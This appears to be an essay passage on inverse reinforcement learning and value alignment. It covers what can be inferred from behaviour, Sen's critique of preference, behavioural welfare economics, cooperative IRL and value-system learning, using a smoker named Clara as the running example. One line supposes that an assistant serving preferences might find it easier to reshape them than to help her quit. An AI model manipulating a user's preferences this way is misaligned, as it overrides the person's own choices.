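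*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a predictor can infer from a person who is still learning. The learner sees the reward after each action, while the predictor sees only the actions. One way to describe a competent learner is that she has no regret in the long run, which means that her average shortfall per step, compared with always taking the best fixed action, goes to zero as the number of steps grows.

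The predictor can then learn which action is best by always guessing that it is the learner's last action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the predictor's total shortfall is at most the learner's plus 1. When there are several states, the predictor remembers her last action in each, and its total shortfall exceeds hers by at most the number of states.

But the predictor can't learn how much she prefers it. This is the same problem as with the perfect demonstrator. If she always takes the same action, she has no regret whether the other actions are worthless or just as good. No predictor can be right about both cases, so in at least one of them the total error in the estimated reward grows in proportion to time.

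The predictor can estimate rewards better if the learner keeps making mistakes of a known kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who chooses by the softmax rule, using reward estimates that become accurate over time. The predictor assumes a scale for the noise and a sum for the rewards, then uses the logarithms of her past action frequencies as estimates of the rewards. If her total error grows like the square root of time, the predictor's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error goes to zero. For example, her early confusion about which films she likes would gradually stop affecting the predictor's estimates.

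This guarantee applies only once she has tried every action, and it is weak if she takes some of them very rarely. With several states, it covers the long-run worth of actions rather than their immediate rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a predictor could also match a softmax learner's final choice probabilities at a similar rate. They also acknowledge that real people's limits are unlike softmax noise. In this case the useful information comes from the mistakes, and the predictor can use it only if it knows in advance what form they take.

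### When the wrong motive predicts better

Steinhardt and Evans argue that accurate forecasts often won't reveal when the modeler has misunderstood the demonstrator. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A modeler who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 percent of the days correctly. A modeler who understands the goal could in principle predict every day correctly, but even a small misunderstanding of how the tasks lead to the goal could bring the accuracy below 99 percent.

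Log loss can also favor the modeler who has the wrong motive. If the first modeler gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day, the loss is 1.0 nats over the first 99 days and 4.6 on the last, or 5.6 in total. If the modeler who understands the goal is a little less sure of the details and gives what actually happens a probability of 0.94 every day, the total loss is higher, at 6.2 nats.

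Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a more detailed record of behavior would help show why a person acts. Someone studying for an exam reads the chapters it covers, which would be a strange coincidence if they just enjoyed studying. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but warn that a model that captures the real mechanism can still predict behavior less accurately than a cruder one. A change of circumstances would be a better test. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, a modeler who thought the person enjoyed boring tasks would wrongly predict that they would continue.

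Their last example is harder to test. Bob, a long-term smoker, would keep smoking even if a treatment that always works were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or expects to start again whatever he does. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior correctly in a wide range of circumstances, but Steinhardt and Evans think that someone who wanted to help Bob should still not offer him cigarettes. They conclude that predicting what people do is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning what they value. Some explanations of Bob's smoking make different predictions, since a man in denial might quit after seeing convincing evidence. But if he would smoke whatever he learned and whatever treatment was available, no experiment on his smoking would show whether he is addicted and wishes he weren't, or enjoys smoking and is glad he does it.

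## Whether a correctly recovered preference is a value

Suppose an experimenter solved these problems and knew both what someone's rewards are and how that person plans. Clara smokes every evening after dinner. A cigarette is worth 4 to her when she smokes it, and the coughing and tiredness it causes the next day are worth −6. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so tomorrow counts for half, and with the packet in front of her the cigarette is worth 4 − 6/2 = 1. When she books a hotel a week ahead, the same cigarette is worth 4/8 − 6/9, or about −0.17, so she takes a room where she can't smoke. She also tells her friends that she wants to quit.

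These numbers explain all her choices. Suppose a software assistant does Clara's shopping and must decide whether to buy cigarettes for tonight. With her discounting, they are worth buying. If the assistant counts tomorrow as much as today, each cigarette is worth 4 − 6 = −2, and it should not buy them. Knowing exactly how impatient Clara is doesn't settle whether someone acting for her should be just as impatient.

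### One ranking for four purposes

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen argued that economists use a single preference ranking for too many purposes. They expect it to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarize what they think should be done, and describe what they actually do (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Sen thinks a person with no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool," even though the theory counts anyone who chooses consistently as rational.

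His argument depends on three motives listed in Peter and Schmid's *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005): narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. People act from sympathy when the welfare of others affects their own. They act from commitment when they choose an option they believe will leave them worse off than another available one, for instance because a rule or promise requires it.

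Clara never smokes in the living room when her daughter is home. Suppose a modeler correctly recovers a weight of −3 on smoking there when her daughter is home. Clara might dislike her daughter's complaints, or it might upset her to hear her daughter cough, or she might have promised not to smoke there. An air filter would solve the problem if the cough upsets her, but it wouldn't release her from a promise.

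A reward function can represent the promise, but only in a strange way. If keeping a promise adds 2 to Clara's reward, an assistant that maximizes her reward has a reason to talk her into making more promises. If breaking one subtracts 2 instead, the assistant has a reason to stop her from making any. People who take promises seriously don't think of them in either of these ways.

*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that Sen suggests expressing moral judgments as a ranking of preference rankings. John Harsanyi had already given each person an ethical ranking and a personal one, but his approach provides no basis for choosing between them when they conflict. Clara can act on her wish for cigarettes and still prefer not to have it. A reward fitted to her behavior in the evenings would describe only the wishes she acts on.

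One could reply that a preference should already take everything into account, including promises. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* takes this view, following Hausman, and accepts that satisfying someone's preferences then has no necessary connection with their welfare. This may be the best way to keep a single ranking, but the assistant would need other information to know whether it was making Clara's life better or helping her make a sacrifice.

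The same paper argues that people have commitments to their own future, which limit how much they ought to discount it. It concludes that addictive behavior is not rational, contrary to Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction. On this view, Clara's discounting is open to criticism, and the assistant shouldn't copy it. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how she ought to choose, which a record of her choices can't establish.

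### When someone's choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to assess welfare without making assumptions about people's underlying objectives. In their framework, option x is better for a person than option y if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle, and any criterion that distinguishes more finely between options must sometimes overrule a choice. Bernheim defends this approach in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, arguing that assumptions about underlying objectives may be impossible to verify.

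If Clara never buys the more expensive of two identical packets, the assistant should buy the cheaper one. But given the choice, she sometimes smokes and sometimes abstains, so the criterion doesn't settle whether she should quit. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion leaves some questions open, and they allow for refinements, such as ignoring choices based on false information about the options. That refinement wouldn't help here, because Clara knows what cigarettes do to her.

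For Bob, the smoker who would go on smoking in any circumstances, the criterion ranks smoking above quitting, even if he hates being addicted.

The criterion also works poorly with the MCE model. It can rank routes only if the traveler never chooses some of them, but a soft-optimal traveler takes every available route on some mornings. An analyst would first have to decide which of the traveler's choices were noise, and Bernheim and Rangel wanted to avoid that kind of judgment.

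Many behavioral economists make that judgment. They treat some choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen otherwise. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the approach, describe bad decisions as those people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Clara would presumably quit if she had complete self-control.

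In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains the shell's errors, but nobody offers a psychological explanation of the inner agent's rationality, which the theory takes for granted. They also doubt that it is always clear what such an agent would want. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what price they would sell it, and asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. The median valuation was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers, although both groups could leave with the same things. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

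Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, people who pay more than they need to are making a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. There is no similar ranking of an apple against a chocolate bar. Likewise, they argue that a parent may be right to refuse a two-year-old more chocolate, but the child isn't mistaken about what would be pleasant.

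Clara's pleasure in smoking is just as real. The claim that she would quit if she had complete self-control assumes that she would use it to carry out a plan to quit. She could also use it to carry out a decision to enjoy her cigarettes and stop feeling guilty.

Choices made in advance can depend on passing states too, so Clara's hotel booking is not necessarily more trustworthy for being made calmly and ahead of time. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, whatever the time of delivery. If Clara booked her hotel during a craving, she might ask for a different room.

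*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that economists can reconstruct preferences in this way without imagining an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. This avoids the odd psychology, but it doesn't determine what the assistant should buy, because Clara's attitudes would fit together if she either quit or stopped wanting to quit.

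### Behavior as evidence

Stuart Russell, who helped introduce inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and should treat human behavior as their ultimate source of information about them. By preferences he means everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Since he treats behavior as evidence of preferences rather than their definition, a machine could conclude that someone who smokes every day would rather not smoke.

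*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, describes a game in which a person and a robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The robot therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction.

For example, suppose the assistant estimates a 60 percent chance that cigarettes are good for Clara by her own standards, with a value of 1, and a 40 percent chance that they are bad for her, with a value of −2. Buying them has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and not buying them has a value of 0. If the assistant asks, and she answers according to her own standards, it buys them only when they are good for her, and the expected value is 0.6. An assistant already certain of the answer would gain nothing by asking.

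This is a strong argument for keeping the uncertainty. Its weak point is the assumption that people's answers reflect their standards. If the assistant asks after dinner and Clara says yes whatever her standards are, asking is worth −0.2, the same as buying the cigarettes without asking and worse than leaving them out. To allow for this, the assistant would need to know how her cravings affect her answers, which requires a theory of her mistakes.

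Russell has contributed to work that begins to relax such assumptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for instance, allow for a person who is still learning what she likes. But their theory assumes that her true rewards stay fixed while she learns, so it doesn't cover someone whose tastes change or who wishes she had different ones.

### The reasons behind a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even for a machine that stays uncertain about them. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct their preferences from reasons, which involve richer ideas such as health, honesty or beauty. A model without those reasons is unlikely to extend the preferences to new options in ways that people would endorse. If a shop starts selling cigarettes without nicotine, for example, whether Clara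 would welcome them depends on whether she smokes for the nicotine, the taste or ten minutes alone on the balcony.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a single reward can't represent some of what people care about. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't favor keeping a promise unless the state records that the promise was made. A modeler can add that record, but options that people can't compare are harder to deal with. They give the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. If people chose each country half the time, the MCE model would give the two equal rewards. But if the options were equally good, a small payment for choosing one should decide the matter, and for many people it wouldn't.

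The most serious difficulty is that preferences can change. Clara might quit smoking and after a year find smoke disgusting, or she might keep smoking and after a year no longer want to quit. In both cases she ends up with what she then prefers, and neither outcome need result from better information. An assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences might find it easier to change them than to help her quit. It could instead serve the preferences she would have if she knew more and thought harder, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard as a partial solution. But this doesn't settle which preferences to serve when well-informed people come to care about different things.

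They object to preferences as the final target, so they accept learning rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. For a general assistant, they propose the standard of what a good assistant would do. Such an assistant would respect Clara's deeper values as well as her immediate requests, help her make an informed choice, and not pretend to know which option is best when the choice is hard. They point out that developers already do something similar when asking people to judge whether a chatbot's answer is helpful, harmless and truthful. Those judgments concern how well an answer meets a standard and needn't reveal what the judges want for themselves.

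This seems a better description of the assistant's job than maximizing Clara's fitted reward. But someone has to set the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate it, which would again mean collecting judgments that may change with how people are asked. The assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers. Inverse reinforcement learning could help with that, as a source of information about the person rather than as instructions.

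### Learning what a value means

If preferences come from values, perhaps a machine should learn the values directly. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to do this by separating what a value means in a given setting from how much weight an agent gives it. They criticize the cooperative game and similar methods for learning rewards without connecting them to any named value.

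In their example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city center or a slightly slower highway that uses much less fuel. The meaning of each value is a score for each route:

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, with efficiency counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City center | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability still takes the highway, even though it is less efficient. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights depend on the units of the scores, so "twice the weight" means little by itself.

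Their method learns what each value means from comparisons. For each value, experts look at pairs of trajectories and report how much better one is than the other by that value alone. A neural network then learns a reward for each value that reproduces these judgments. The method applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to an agent's behavior only after learning these rewards, to find how much weight the agent gives each value.

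The method was tested on simulated agents that actually chose by a weighted sum. In one simulation, firefighters balanced professionalism (good and safe practice) against what the paper calls proximity (saving as many lives as possible at any risk). The method recovered the weights to within 0.002 and predicted with more than 99 percent accuracy which of two random trajectories an agent would prefer. Finding the weights was easier because the method worked from the agents' exact policies instead of a sample of their behavior.

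The other simulation used part of Shanghai's road network and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced the agents' routes perfectly but sometimes got their values wrong, because fast roads also tend to save fuel and so different weights can explain the same trips. One agent gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. This is the same problem as the mechanic's, except that the features are now named after values. Someone who read the weights literally would wrongly conclude that the agent cared about the environment.

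Before the method can begin, people must also list the relevant values and agree on what each one means, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues admit may not be possible in a multicultural society. They must then provide the comparisons. The simulations used 10,000 pairs for each of the firefighters' values and 7,000 for each of the drivers'. The group has tested a related method on real data about single choices, but not yet on sequences of decisions.

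The separation is still useful. In most inverse reinforcement learning, the modeler names a feature "sustainability", whereas here people's judgments determine what the reward for sustainability measures. But the method infers the weights from behavior, assuming that agents choose by their values and consider anything else only to break ties. It would therefore infer from Clara's evenings that she gives little weight to health. It also scores actions only by how far they promote each value, so her promise poses the same problem for it as for any other reward function.

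### Asking people

The assistant could learn more about Clara by talking to her. If she says that she promised not to smoke near her daughter, the assistant learns why the weight is −3 and knows that an air filter won't help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could contribute too, because they learn from text how people use words such as "helpful" and "honest", which may be hard to learn from choices alone.

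Relying on what people say also has problems. Some psychologists doubt that the reasons people give usually caused their actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that such reasons can still justify an action, which is a fair reply if the aim is to serve Clara rather than to predict her. But her reports may also depend on when the assistant asks. Infante and colleagues cite evidence that people's judgments of their life satisfaction depend on which part of life they are thinking about. If someone has just mentioned lung cancer, Clara may give health more weight than she would an hour later.

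Reflection should reduce such accidents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation, which would usually favor Clara's wish to quit over her evening cigarette. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the preferences she forms after more thought should take priority. Someone who thinks people plan too much and enjoy too little would disagree, and Clara might be unable to say which is better even after long thought.

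Clara can also correct the assistant when it gets something wrong, which is especially valuable if the modeler left out something she cares about. But her corrections can conflict too. On Sunday she tells the assistant not to buy cigarettes on Friday, and on Friday evening she tells it to buy them. If the assistant always follows her latest instruction, it will act on her craving, but keeping to the earlier one means overruling her.

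They could agree that any request for cigarettes takes effect only after two days. By her own discounting, a cigarette would then be worth 4/3 − 6/4, or about −0.17, so she would no longer ask for one. She would accept this rule on Sunday but want to cancel it on Friday evening. The assistant would still have to know which decision to respect.
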